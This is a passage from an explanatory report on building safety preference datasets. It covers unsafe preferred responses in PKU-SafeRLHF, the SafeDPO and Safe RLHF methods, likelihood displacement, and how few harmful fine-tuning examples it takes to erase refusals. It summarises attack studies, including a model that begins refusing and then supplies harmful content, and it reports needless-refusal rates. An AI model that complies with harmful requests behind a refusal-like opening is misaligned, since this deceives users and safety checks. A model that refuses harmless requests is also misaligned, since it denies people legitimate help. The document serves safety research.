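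The selection of pairs is a better explanation than overzealous judging, which is unlikely because the judge tended to miss harm. If the 43,452 pairs excluded those that the dataset labels safe on both sides, the judge would have found almost no such pairs, and it found only 1.8%. Kumar and colleagues don't describe excluding them, so this is a guess. Their figure doesn't show that four-fifths of all preferred responses in PKU-SafeRLHF are harmful, but a team that trains on a similar selection without checking the labels would be using mostly harmful responses as positive examples.

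The harmlessness ranking seems reliable. When the judge found one response safe and the other unsafe, the safe one was preferred about 98% of the time. The problem comes from the responses, which Ji and colleagues generated with Alpaca models that had learned to follow instructions from a general dataset. They deliberately avoided chat models. If both responses in a pair are unsafe, the positive example will be unsafe however they are ranked.

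The helpfulness ranking is far riskier to use on its own, because Ji and colleagues tell annotators to judge helpfulness without considering safety. In one example from the guidelines, a user asks how to steal corporate secrets, both responses explain how, and the more concise one ranks higher. Before training on a public dataset, a team should therefore check which ranking determines the "chosen" response.

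### Four cases

A team can avoid most of these problems by labelling each response before looking at the ranking. Every pair then falls into one of four cases:

- If the preferred response is safe and the other is unsafe, keep the pair.
- If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, flip the pair.
- If both are safe, rank them by helpfulness.
- If both are unsafe, discard the pair, or write a new positive example and use one of the unsafe responses as the negative example.

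However, the labels cover only half of clause 8.3(a). Before a response becomes a positive example, someone should also check that it deals reasonably with the risk in the prompt.

Ranking two safe responses by helpfulness is also useful for dangerous prompts. In an example from Ji and colleagues' guidelines, a user wants to hurt someone with acid. A refusal that explains the danger and what to do after skin contact ranks above "Sorry, I can't help you". By the same rule, a proper answer to a harmless prompt that looks dangerous ranks above a needless refusal.

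The procedure would keep 10,931 of Kumar and colleagues' 92,840 pairs, flip about 1,000 and rank about 43,000 by helpfulness. Little is lost by discarding the other 38,000 or so, in which both responses are unsafe, and even a small clean dataset can make models much safer. Kumar and colleagues trained three models that had no safety guardrails on about 7,400 of their clean pairs. On three sets of dangerous prompts, the average share of harmful responses fell from about 85% to 23.5%, and the models refused no more than 1.6% of harmless XSTest prompts. Sorting the same pairs from easy to hard and training in three stages brought the harmful share down to 9.9%. A pair counted as easy if the model's own answer already resembled the safe response more than the unsafe one. The researchers didn't train on the uncleaned pairs for comparison, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from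 cleaning.

Discarding a pair can also remove its prompt from the dataset, and these are often the prompts the model handles worst. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, models trained with ordinary DPO gave harmful responses to 29.7% of test prompts in categories that made up less than 5% of the training data, compared with 16.5% in better-covered categories. Malware accounted for 2.1% of the training prompts but 11.8% of the test prompts. The smaller categories may be harder for other reasons, but a team should at least count its prompts by category before and after cleaning. If a category nearly disappears, it is worth paying someone to write new positive examples.

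Another option is to collect several responses to each prompt. BeaverTails has many prompts with both safe and unsafe responses, and Kumar and colleagues paired every safe response with every unsafe one, up to 50 pairs per prompt. This produced 45,175 pairs from 4,617 prompts, about four times as many pairs as in PiKacHHU. After DPO on these pairs, Llama 3 8B gave harmful responses 72.2% of the time, compared with about 22% after DPO on PiKacHHU. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the BeaverTails pairs are still noisy. The repetition may also matter, since nearly ten pairs per prompt add far less variety than the same number of pairs with different prompts would.

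### SafeDPO: changing the pairs before training

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, build much the same procedure into the training method. They start with pairs ranked by helpfulness, in which each response also has a safety label. The method keeps a pair if the preferred response is safe, flips it if only the other response is safe, and discards it if both are unsafe. It then trains on the result with a slightly modified DPO loss:

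$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SafeDPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(g_\theta - (h^- - h^+)\,\Delta\right)\right]$$

Here $g_\theta$ is the gap between the two responses in the ordinary DPO loss. The label $h^+$ is 1 if the positive example is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and $h^-$ labels the negative example in the same way. The developer chooses the safety margin $\Delta$.

When both responses are safe, the extra term is zero and training proceeds as usual. When one is safe and the other unsafe, the model has to reach a wider gap before the loss becomes small. The gap is zero at the start of training, so the loss is about 0.69 without a margin and about 10 with a margin of 10. The margin also keeps the pair influential for longer. Ordinary DPO gives a pair half its maximum weight at the start and less as the gap grows, whereas with a margin of 10 the weight starts near its maximum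 and falls to half only when the gap reaches 10.

The rule for changing the pairs follows from a requirement that the model never give an unsafe response. Kim and colleagues assign every unsafe response a reward of minus infinity. The best possible model then gives those responses a probability of zero and divides all the probability among the safe ones, favouring the more helpful. A safe response must therefore always rank above an unsafe one, which justifies swapping the two when the unsafe one was preferred. Two unsafe responses both have a probability of zero, so ranking them serves no purpose. The proof assumes that the safety labels are correct and that the reference model gives some probability to a safe response for every prompt, which is reasonable because a refusal is nearly always possible.

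The margin has a weaker justification. *BSO* (2026) points out that it is a heuristic and doesn't follow from the training objective. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin leaves the best solution unchanged, but real training stops well short of that solution. Kim and colleagues recommend a margin between 0 and 10, and found that a margin of 50 made the model less helpful.

### Safe RLHF: a separate model of harm

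Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, keep helpfulness and harm apart throughout training. They train a reward model on the helpfulness ranking and a second model, called a cost model, on the harmlessness ranking and the safety labels. The cost model learns from this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(C(x,y_a)-C(x,y_b)\right) + \log\sigma\!\left(s_a\,C(x,y_a)\right) + \log\sigma\!\left(s_b\,C(x,y_b)\right)\right]$$

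$C$ is the cost, $y_a$ is the more harmful response and $y_b$ is the less harmful one. The labels $s_a$ and $s_b$ are $+1$ for an unsafe response and $-1$ for a safe one. The first term pushes the cost of the more harmful response above that of the less harmful one. The other two terms push the cost of unsafe responses above zero and the cost of safe responses below zero.

When both answers are harmful, the cost model can give one a cost of 3 and the other a cost of 1, which records that the second is safer without treating it as safe. A team can therefore learn something about severity from pairs that SafeDPO discards.

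Reinforcement learning then maximizes the average reward while trying to keep the average cost below a limit. A weight on the cost rises when the model exceeds the limit and falls when the model is well below it. Dai and colleagues ran the whole process three times, writing new attacks and collecting new labels for the later rounds.

A weakness of this method is that it limits only the *average* cost. If nine responses each have a cost of −1 and a tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, so the model meets a limit of zero despite one very harmful response. Dai and colleagues let the developer tighten the limit, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that the method offers no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet it.

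Ji and colleagues compared Safe RLHF on separate rankings with ordinary reinforcement learning on a single combined ranking. For the model based on Llama 2, evaluators found the Safe RLHF version more harmless than the original in 94.0% of comparisons, compared with 88.6% for the version trained on the combined ranking. Safe RLHF also improved helpfulness slightly more. But the training methods also differed, so the gain may not come from the annotation alone.

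### How the methods compare

Kim and colleagues tested both methods, along with several versions of DPO, on a 7-billion-parameter model and about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. They also tested published models trained with SACPO, which trains for helpfulness first and safety afterwards. On XSTest, with GPT-5.1 as the judge, the results were:

| Training method | Safe responses to unsafe prompts | Harmless prompts needlessly refused |
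|---|---|---|
| DPO on the helpfulness ranking | 14.5% | 0% |
| The same, without pairs whose positive example is unsafe | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO on the harmlessness ranking | 81.5% | 4% |
| Safe RLHF | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SACPO | 86% | 2.4% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

The second row is the most important for clause 8.3(a) because it shows that safe positive examples are not enough on their own. Every positive example in that dataset was labeled safe, but nearly three-quarters of the model's responses to unsafe prompts were unsafe. DPO on the harmlessness ranking did much better, although that ranking allows unsafe positive examples.

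This is probably because the filter removed the most instructive pairs. When an unsafe response is more helpful than a safe one, the filter deletes the pair, while SafeDPO reverses it to teach the model to prefer the safe response. The margin can't make up for the missing pairs. On the dataset's own test prompts, adding a margin of 10 to the filtered version raised the share of safe responses only from 50.5% to 62.1%, while SafeDPO reached 97.2%. The starting model also mattered. Kim and colleagues had first fine-tuned it on the same dataset, and people judged only 43% of its responses safe before any preference training.

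SafeDPO reached its 100% while needlessly refusing about four times as many harmless prompts as Safe RLHF. In a human evaluation on 100 questions, people rated 94.3% of SafeDPO's responses safe, compared with 93.2% of Safe RLHF's, and found the two about equally helpful. The best reason to choose SafeDPO is probably that it is much simpler to run, because it needs no reward model, cost model or reinforcement learning.

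The choice of judge can determine whether one method appears more helpful than another. When Kim and colleagues scored responses with a reward model very similar to the one used to train Safe RLHF, Safe RLHF got 10 out of 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO got 1.3. Safe RLHF's advantage disappeared with independent judges. A team that trains against a reward model shouldn't use a very similar one to evaluate the result.

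### Ten pairs worked through

The ten invented pairs below show how the procedure works in practice. The labels give the preferred response first.

| Pair | User's request | Preferred response | Other response | Labels | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How to get through a neighbour's locked door | Declines and explains that this would be burglary | Describes a method | Safe, unsafe | Keep |
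| 2 | A fake doctor's note | Writes the note | Declines and explains how to ask for a real one | Unsafe, safe | Flip |
| 3 | How to hide income from the tax office | Warns that this is illegal, then describes a method | Declines and suggests legal ways to pay less tax | Unsafe, safe | Flip |
| 4 | How to shoot a portrait in poor light | Refuses to discuss shooting people | Explains the camera settings | Safe, safe | Make the other response the positive example |
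| 5 | How to drive home drunk without being stopped | "I can't help with that" | Declines, explains the danger and suggests a taxi | Safe, safe | Make the other response the positive example |
| 6 | How to steal a bicycle | Gives brief instructions | Gives detailed instructions | Unsafe, unsafe | Write a new positive example |
| 7 | Fake reviews of a rival restaurant | Produces a string of symbols | Writes the reviews | Safe, unsafe | Replace the positive example |
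| 8 | How to tamper with an electricity meter | Repeats the question | Replies that it doesn't understand | Safe, safe | Write a new positive example or discard |
| 9 | How to make a virus spread more easily between people | Outlines an approach | Outlines a different approach | Unsafe, unsafe | Delete both and write a refusal |
| 10 | How to claim a refund for a phone the user broke on purpose | Declines and suggests a repair shop | Gives the same reply with one word changed | Safe, safe | Discard |

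Only the first pair goes into the dataset unchanged. If the team had trained on the original rankings, four of the ten positive examples would have contained risk content.

Pair 3 needs careful labelling, because an annotator who reads only the opening warning might mark the preferred response safe, and the pair would then pass with an unsafe positive example. A rule that uses only safety labels, such as SafeDPO's, would keep pair 7 unchanged and train the model to answer with symbols. Ranking pair 8 by helpfulness would be just as bad, because neither response deals with the request. Pair 8 resembles much of the unhelpful 44.5% that Chehbouni and colleagues found in HH.

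For pair 6, the team can have the model draft the new refusal and a person check it. The better negative example is probably whichever of the two old responses is closer to what the model currently says. The new refusal should be about as specific as the response it replaces, or the model could learn to prefer short or vague answers in general.

Pair 9 needs stricter treatment. The standard allows risk content in negative examples, but a file of plausible advice on making viruses more contagious is dangerous in itself because anyone who obtains a copy could misuse it. The team can delete both responses and use the new refusal in supervised fine-tuning, which needs no negative example.

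## What the training objective does with an unsafe positive example

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy an unsafe positive example, while preference training, whether with DPO or a reward model, only compares it with another response.

### Fine-tuning copies the whole response

For each possible next token, a model computes a score called a logit. It exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results to get probabilities that add up to one. If the example's token has probability $p$, the fine-tuning loss pushes its logit up in proportion to $1-p$ and pushes every other token's logit down in proportion to that token's own probability. The upward push is 0.98 when $p$ is 0.02, but only 0.05 when $p$ is 0.95.

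A model that already has some safety training probably assigns the lowest probability to the dangerous tokens, so these produce the largest gradients. Suppose the example is a reply about hiding income from the tax office that warns the user and then describes a method. The model might have given a high probability to ending the response after the warning. Fine-tuning lowers that probability because the annotator's response continues. The model learns to give the warning and then go on to describe the method.

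Teams that use DPO often have the same problem because they first fine-tune on the positive examples. Rafailov and colleagues sometimes did this, and so did Chehbouni and colleagues with the HH data, which includes many harmful preferred responses. DPO then uses the fine-tuned model as its reference, so the penalty for moving away from the reference partly preserves what the model has just learned from those examples.

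Some preference methods include a loss term that trains the model to copy a preferred response. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, RRHF, which ranks several responses and adds a fine-tuning term for the one with the highest reward. If every candidate is unsafe, this term trains the model to reproduce an unsafe response.

### An example with three responses

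The DPO loss has no such term. For one pair, a training step moves the parameters in this direction:

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\, w\,(g^+ - g^-)$$

Here $g^+$ is the change in the parameters that raises the log-probability of the positive example fastest, $g^-$ is the same for the negative example, and $w$ is the pair's weight, which shrinks as the gap between the two responses grows. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai et al., 2025) simplifies this by giving each whole response a single logit. The normalizing terms then cancel, so the step raises the positive example's logit and lowers the negative example's. The formula doesn't depend on whether either response is safe.

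Suppose a model has only three possible responses to a dangerous request. It refuses with probability 0.6, gives a mildly harmful answer with probability 0.3, and gives a severely harmful one with probability 0.1. An annotator prefers the mild answer to the severe one, and training on that pair raises the mild answer's logit by 1 and lowers the severe answer's by 1.

Adding 1 to a logit multiplies the response's share by $e$, about 2.72, before normalization. The mild answer's share becomes 0.82, the severe answer's becomes 0.04 and the refusal's stays at 0.6. Dividing each share by the total, 1.45, gives the second row of the table. The last two rows show the same step with a refusal as the positive example.

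| Training pair | Refusal | Mild harm | Severe harm | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Mild over severe | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| Refusal over mild | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Refusal over severe | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

The annotator ranked the pair correctly, and training made the severe answer rarer. But the model now gives a harmful answer 59% of the time, up from 40%. The refusal's logit hasn't moved, but its probability falls because the mild answer gains more than the severe one loses.

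The result depends on the model's starting probabilities. If the severe answer had a probability of 0.3 and the mild one 0.1, the first step would lower total harm from 0.40 to 0.39. The mild answer would then be more likely than the severe one, and a second step of the same size would raise total harm to 0.57.

The mild-over-severe pair makes harmful answers more common, but it still lowers expected harm if a severe answer is more than about three and a half times as bad as a mild one. A team worried mainly about mass-casualty weapons might accept that trade-off. But it would do better to use a refusal as the positive example, since the two pairs that do so make both mild and severe harm rarer.

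The example leaves out that real responses share parameters. A language model has no separate logit for each complete response, so training on one pair changes the probability of many other responses. Learning to prefer the vaguer of two harmful answers might make a model vaguer, or cautious enough to refuse. Kim and colleagues' results with the harmlessness ranking show that a dataset containing unsafe positive examples can still make a model safer, although the safe positive examples may account for the improvement.

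*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) gives some reason to worry about the positive example in particular. It splits DPO into the part that raises the probability of the positive example and the part that lowers the probability of the negative one. The first part accounted for most of the model's movement towards its training targets, while the second mainly affected responses unlike the training data, and only later in training.

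### What a reward model learns from two unsafe responses

Teams that use reinforcement learning train a reward model on the pairs first, with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\right)\right]$$

The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. A reward model that gives the mild answer 5 and the severe answer 3 has the same loss as one that gives them −3 and −5. Rafailov and colleagues state in a lemma that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the rewards leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, therefore describes a reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons, "not an absolute measurement device".

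The missing zero point is harmless in itself, because adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change which responses reinforcement learning favours. But if both responses in a pair are harmful, the loss doesn't determine whether a refusal should score above the milder answer, between the two or below both. The reward model has to generalize from other prompts. If those prompts include refusals preferred over harmful answers, it will probably score the refusal above both. If they mostly don't, it may have learned only that less detail is better, or that a disclaimer helps.

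A high reward doesn't mean a response is safe. If a team samples several answers and uses the highest-scoring one as its positive example, that answer may still be unsafe because all the sampled answers may be.

Dai and colleagues' cost model is trained on safe-or-unsafe labels as well as rankings, so a cost of zero separates safe responses from unsafe ones. But the rankings can outweigh the labels. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives an example in which annotators label a response safe but consistently rank it as more harmful than another safe response, whose cost is −0.9. With about five responses per prompt, there are twice as many comparisons as labels, and the loss is lowest when the first response has a cost of about +0.1, which counts as unsafe. By the same arithmetic, an unsafe response consistently ranked as less harmful than one with a cost of +0.9 would end up at about −0.1, and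 the cost model would treat it as safe.

### When the positive example is a refusal

Clean positive examples would prevent all of this, but DPO may still not make refusals more likely. Its loss can fall while both the preferred and the rejected response lose probability. Lambert calls this effect preference displacement. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment* and show that it can undo a model's safety training.

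They tried to make two models refuse more dangerous requests, though both already refused most of them. For each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, they sampled two responses from each model, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. They always preferred a refusal to a non-refusal, and used a general reward model to choose between two responses of the same type. They then trained each model with DPO on its own pairs.

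On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Nothing in the data trained the models to be more helpful, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drop.

In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Razin and colleagues traced the problem to this similarity and reproduced it by training models on a single prompt with one-word answers, such as "No" as the positive example and "Never" as the negative one. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and much of the lost probability went to forms of "Yes".

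Training a model with DPO to prefer "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" more likely because of how the model scores tokens. It turns the prompt into a vector and scores each token by how well the token's own vector lines up with it. In an invented example, these vectors lie on one line, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 1.5. DPO moves the prompt's vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is −0.5. Each token's score changes by its position times the move, so "Never" loses 0.75, "No" loses 0.5 and "Yes" gains 0.5. "No" has risen relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" is the only token whose score has increased.

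Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, but the same principle applies. If two responses share most of their meaning, subtracting one from the other removes much of what made the positive example a refusal, and the difference may point towards compliance.

### Measuring similarity

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

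$$\text{CHES}_x(y^+, y^-) = \left\langle \sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|} h_{x,\,y^+_{<k}},\; \sum_{k=1}^{|y^-|} h_{x,\,y^-_{<k}} \right\rangle - \left\| \sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|} h_{x,\,y^+_{<k}} \right\|^2$$

The model computes the vector $h_{x,\,y_{<k}}$ from the prompt and the response so far, just before it chooses token $k$. The formula adds up these vectors for each response, takes the inner product of the two sums and subtracts the squared length of the positive example's sum. If the positive sum is (3, 1) and the negative sum is (3, 2), the score is 11 − 10 = 1. If the negative sum is (−1, 2), the score is −1 − 10 = −11. A higher score means that the responses are more similar and, according to the theory, that the positive example loses more probability.

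To test this, the researchers took groups of 512 pairs with low, medium and high scores from general preference datasets and trained a separate model on each group. On the UltraFeedback dataset, positive examples lost more probability in the high-scoring group than in the medium one, and gained probability in the low-scoring group. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, didn't predict the losses.

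The score depends partly on length, since a longer negative example adds more terms to the inner product. Razin and colleagues therefore used a length-corrected version for their safety data and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. DPO on those pairs raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more.

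Adding a fine-tuning term for the positive example also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did. Training on human-labeled responses from a varied set of models prevented the drop too.

In most of the high-scoring pairs, both responses were refusals or neither was. When the researchers trained only on the pairs without a refusal, the refusal rate again dropped. This is the closest real counterpart to the mild-over-severe pair, and the effect is in the same direction, but the mechanism is different. The preferred answers also became less likely, whereas the mild answer in the three-response example became more likely. The reward model also ranked the responses in those pairs by general quality, not by harm.

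This complicates the advice to rank two safe responses by helpfulness. That advice still seems fine for harmless prompts, and Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general training. For a dangerous prompt with two refusals, a team can use the better refusal in supervised fine-tuning or pair it with an unsafe response. It shouldn't assume that filling a DPO dataset with pairs of near-identical refusals is harmless.

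### Later work on displacement

Researchers still consider the problem unsolved. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a critical issue for DPO and its variants and also links it to pairs of similar responses.

But displacement doesn't always make a model less safe. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models from eight families on ordinary instructions, then trained them on PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. They tracked probabilities in one model, Gemma 2, and found that both DPO and SafeDPO sharply lowered the probability of the preferred responses. Across the models, both methods still ranked among the best at resisting harmful requests, though with more needless refusals and poorer answers. The lost probability presumably went largely to other safe replies. The outcome may have been so different from Razin and colleagues' because these models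 had no earlier safety training to undo and their pairs didn't come from a model that already refused most of the time.

Their own method, Suan, adds a penalty whenever the probability of either response rises above or falls below the reference. DPO penalizes only changes in the gap between the two, so both probabilities can fall together. In their tests, Suan came close to DPO on harmlessness without the extra needless refusals.

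Zhao, Cai and colleagues identify another weakness in DPO, which is that the weight $w$ shrinks as the gap grows, even if the gap grows only because the harmful answer becomes less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.05 once the gap in log-probability has grown by 30, a modest change for a response of a hundred tokens. DPO then almost stops training on the pair, even if the model is still unlikely to refuse.

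One method replaces the DPO loss with two separate terms. The first fine-tunes the model on the refusal at full strength throughout training, and the second lowers the probability of the harmful response. The method also adds the opening words of a harmful response after some prompts and trains the model to refuse from there, so that it learns to stop partway through a harmful answer.

These repairs make clause 8.3(a) more important, because a term that fine-tunes on the positive example protects a refusal from displacement but trains the model just as strongly to reproduce an unsafe positive example.

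### Positive examples from a stronger model

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found that taking positive examples from the best model available can produce a much less safe model.

They fine-tuned six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on a mixture of general and safety data, then built DPO pairs in several ways from the same 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. In three versions, the negative example was the model's own response, and the positive example came from the dataset, GPT-4o or a larger open model. Another version used the dataset's original pairs. In the last version, the model wrote several responses and a reward model picked the best and the worst.

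GPT-4o then rated the harm of each trained model's replies to 100 dangerous prompts on a scale of 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of replies that scored 5.

| Model | Dataset positive, own negative | GPT-4o positive, own negative | Larger model's positive, own negative | Dataset's original pairs | Own responses on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51 | 53 | 47 | 22 | 10 |
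| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 56 | 50 | 27 | 16 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 31 | 30 | 33 | 4 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 56 | 52 | 62 | 25 | 3 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 69 | 66 | 69 | 35 | 27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68 | 66 | 68 | 41 | 29 |

In every row, the model trained on its own responses was the safest. The choice of source made almost no difference on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, for which the researchers built the pairs from general prompts.

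The first and fourth columns are the most revealing comparison because their positive examples come from the same source. Llama 3.1 gave fully harmful replies 27% of the time with the dataset's original negative examples and 64% of the time with its own responses as negatives, so the positive examples can't be the only cause of the problem.

Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute the effect to superficial cues. A simple linear classifier could tell GPT-4o's responses from the model's own almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell to nearly zero within the first few steps. A model can widen the gap between two such responses by changing its style, without learning anything about danger. The researchers looked for the cue in the pairs with dataset positives, where the harmful share was 51%. The share was 49% after they matched the average length of the responses, 60% after they removed stray formatting,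 and 53% after they matched relevance to the prompt. None of these differences explains the effect, so a stylistic shortcut remains plausible but unproven.

Part of this may have a simpler explanation. In the first three columns, the model's own response automatically became the negative example. The models already had some safety training, so some of those responses must have been safe, and DPO would have pushed the model away from them. In the last column, a reward model ranked the responses, with the aim of making the safer one the positive example. A fair test would pair GPT-4o's responses only with responses that a judge had labelled unsafe.

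Li and colleagues preferred the model's own refusals to human-written ones. They took both the positive and the negative examples from the same fine-tuned model, instructing it to refuse in one case and not in the other. This is an easy way to get two responses that are similar in style but differ in whether they refuse.

### How different the two responses should be

Razin and colleagues also used the model's own responses for both sides of each pair, but their models became much less safe, probably because of how they chose the pairs. They drew only two responses per prompt from models that already refused most of the time, so most pairs contained two refusals. Wang, Chen and colleagues drew several responses and used the best and the worst, which should give each pair a clearer difference in safety.

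A pair can therefore fail because its responses are too similar in meaning, or because they differ in ways unrelated to safety. Wang, Chen and colleagues found the lowest harm when their linear classifier separated the positive and negative examples moderately well. The models seemed to learn style when the classifier separated the examples almost perfectly, and the safety signal was probably too weak when it could barely separate them.

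*Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect in the same direction. The researchers measured how much the prompt reduces a model's uncertainty about each response, token by token. They split 20,000 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs into those where this figure was similar for both responses and those where it differed more. DPO widened the gap between responses further on the uneven pairs, but the balanced pairs produced a slightly safer Mistral model, by 1.28 percentage points on one test and 4 on another. These differences are too small to justify much extra work on their own, but they are further evidence that a wide gap on the training data is a poor predictor of how safe the model will be.

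*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a more practical check, which scores both responses for risk and discards a pair if the positive example fails an absolute safety threshold or the two scores are too close. The first filter removes pairs that prefer a mildly unsafe response to a severely unsafe one, and the second removes most pairs in which both responses are refusals. Neither filter detects differences in style, so a team should also generate both responses with the model it is training when possible.

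## How few unsafe examples it takes and how far the effect spreads

Training on an unsafe positive example makes that particular answer more likely. A few such examples can also change a model's answers to dangerous requests that appear nowhere in the training data, which is the greater concern for a data team. Most of the evidence comes from attack studies, in which somebody deliberately fine-tunes a finished model on harmful answers. Annotators' mistakes reach a model in a different way, so the results need some interpretation before a team applies them to its own data.

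### A handful of harmful examples

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, took two models with extensive safety training and fine-tuned them on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, going through the examples five times. GPT-4 then rated the models' replies to 330 other harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of replies that scored 5.

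| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 | 88.8 | 87.0 | 91.8 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.3 | 50.0 | 80.3 | 80.0 |

Fine-tuning Llama on ten examples updated its parameters only five times. Ten answers can't teach a model how to do harm in all 11 areas the test covered, so the knowledge must have come from pretraining. The fine-tuning mostly removed the refusals that had kept that knowledge out of the replies. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training makes fairly superficial changes to a model. They used the same system prompt in training and testing, so the figures may overstate the damage in ordinary conversations.

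Those models are old now, but some newer open models are just as easy to damage. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models that can write code on 300 harmful examples, going through them twice. The models' average compliance with requests for malicious code, across three tests, rose from 52% to 95%. Since the average started at 52%, some of these models had little safety to lose. The effect is clearer in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, whose compliance on one test rose from 8% to 98%.

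The 300 examples were general harmful requests, but they weakened Qwen's refusals of malicious-code requests more than either of two 300-example cybersecurity sets did. A team therefore can't assume that training on bad answers about fraud, for example, will change only the model's answers about fraud.

Tian and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly using the models' internal activations. The information was still there, but it no longer reliably led to a refusal. In one fine-tuned model, the researchers found 100 requests for which the chance of opening with a refusal was at least 60%. For 74 of them, the model began to refuse and then supplied harmful content. A check that searches for phrases like "I can't help" would count those replies as safe.

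The harmful fine-tuning also raised needless refusals on XSTest from about 4% to 59% on average. The models had become more likely both to answer dangerous requests and to refuse safe ones.

### Number, share and order

No annotation team would accidentally produce a dataset of only harmful answers. Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, tested a mix of harmful and harmless answers as part of a study of services that let customers fine-tune a company's model on their own data. They first gave Llama 3 8B safety training on 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it on a customer's dataset of mostly maths problems, with some harmful requests and harmful answers mixed in. They used a classifier to judge 1,000 of the resulting model's replies to harmful prompts.

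| Items in the customer's dataset | Harmful answers among them | Harmful share | Harmful replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 16.2% |
| 1,500 | 150 | 10% | 38.7% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 10% | 55.7% |
| 2,500 | 250 | 10% | 63.2% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 57.3% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 71.3% |

When 10% of the training examples were harmful, the model's rate of harmful replies rose from 16.2% to 63.2% as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 2,500 examples. A quality rule that limits only the percentage of harmful examples would not distinguish between these datasets. The number of harmful examples is a much better predictor here, since 200 among 2,000 did about as much damage as 300 among 1,000.

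Most of the damage must have come from the harmful answers, although the extra training on a larger dataset could also weaken refusals. When a filter removed the harmful items from the largest dataset before training, the model gave harmful replies only 4.4% of the time.

The order of training made an even bigger difference. The next table compares training on safety data before the customer's data with training on a mixture of the two. The customer's dataset always has 1,000 items, and the figures are again percentages of harmful replies.

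| Safety training | No harmful answers | 100 harmful answers | 300 harmful answers | 500 harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, before the customer's data | 4.9 | 48.1 | 78.2 | 79.8 |
| 10,000 items, before the customer's data | 2.2 | 16.2 | 57.3 | 71.3 |
| 1,000 items, mixed with the customer's data | 0.9 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 15.7 |

Training on a thousand safety items together with the harmful answers protected the model far better than training on ten thousand safety items beforehand. The mixed runs started from a model with no safety training, so they resemble a developer's own first round of fine-tuning on a dataset with some errors. The other two rows resemble errors in the data for a later stage.

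A developer should therefore be strictest about the data it uses last. This also supports clause 8.2(a) of GB/T 45674-2025, which bans risk content in functional data. After safety training has finished, a model may still be trained on a batch of ordinary tasks that contains an unsafe answer and no refusals to counter it.

Adding safety examples to the later stage also helps. When Qi and colleagues added examples from Bianchi's dataset to their 100 harmful ones, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies with the worst score fell from 91.8% to 72.1% with 10 safety examples, 26.4% with 50 and 23.0% with 100. Even the lowest of these rates was far above the 1.8% measured before any fine-tuning. Ham and colleagues tried a similar remedy on their largest dataset, and harmful replies fell from 63.2% to 11.3%.

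The number of bad examples is only a rough measure of their effect, because some do more damage than others. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's later misbehaviour.

### Emergent misalignment

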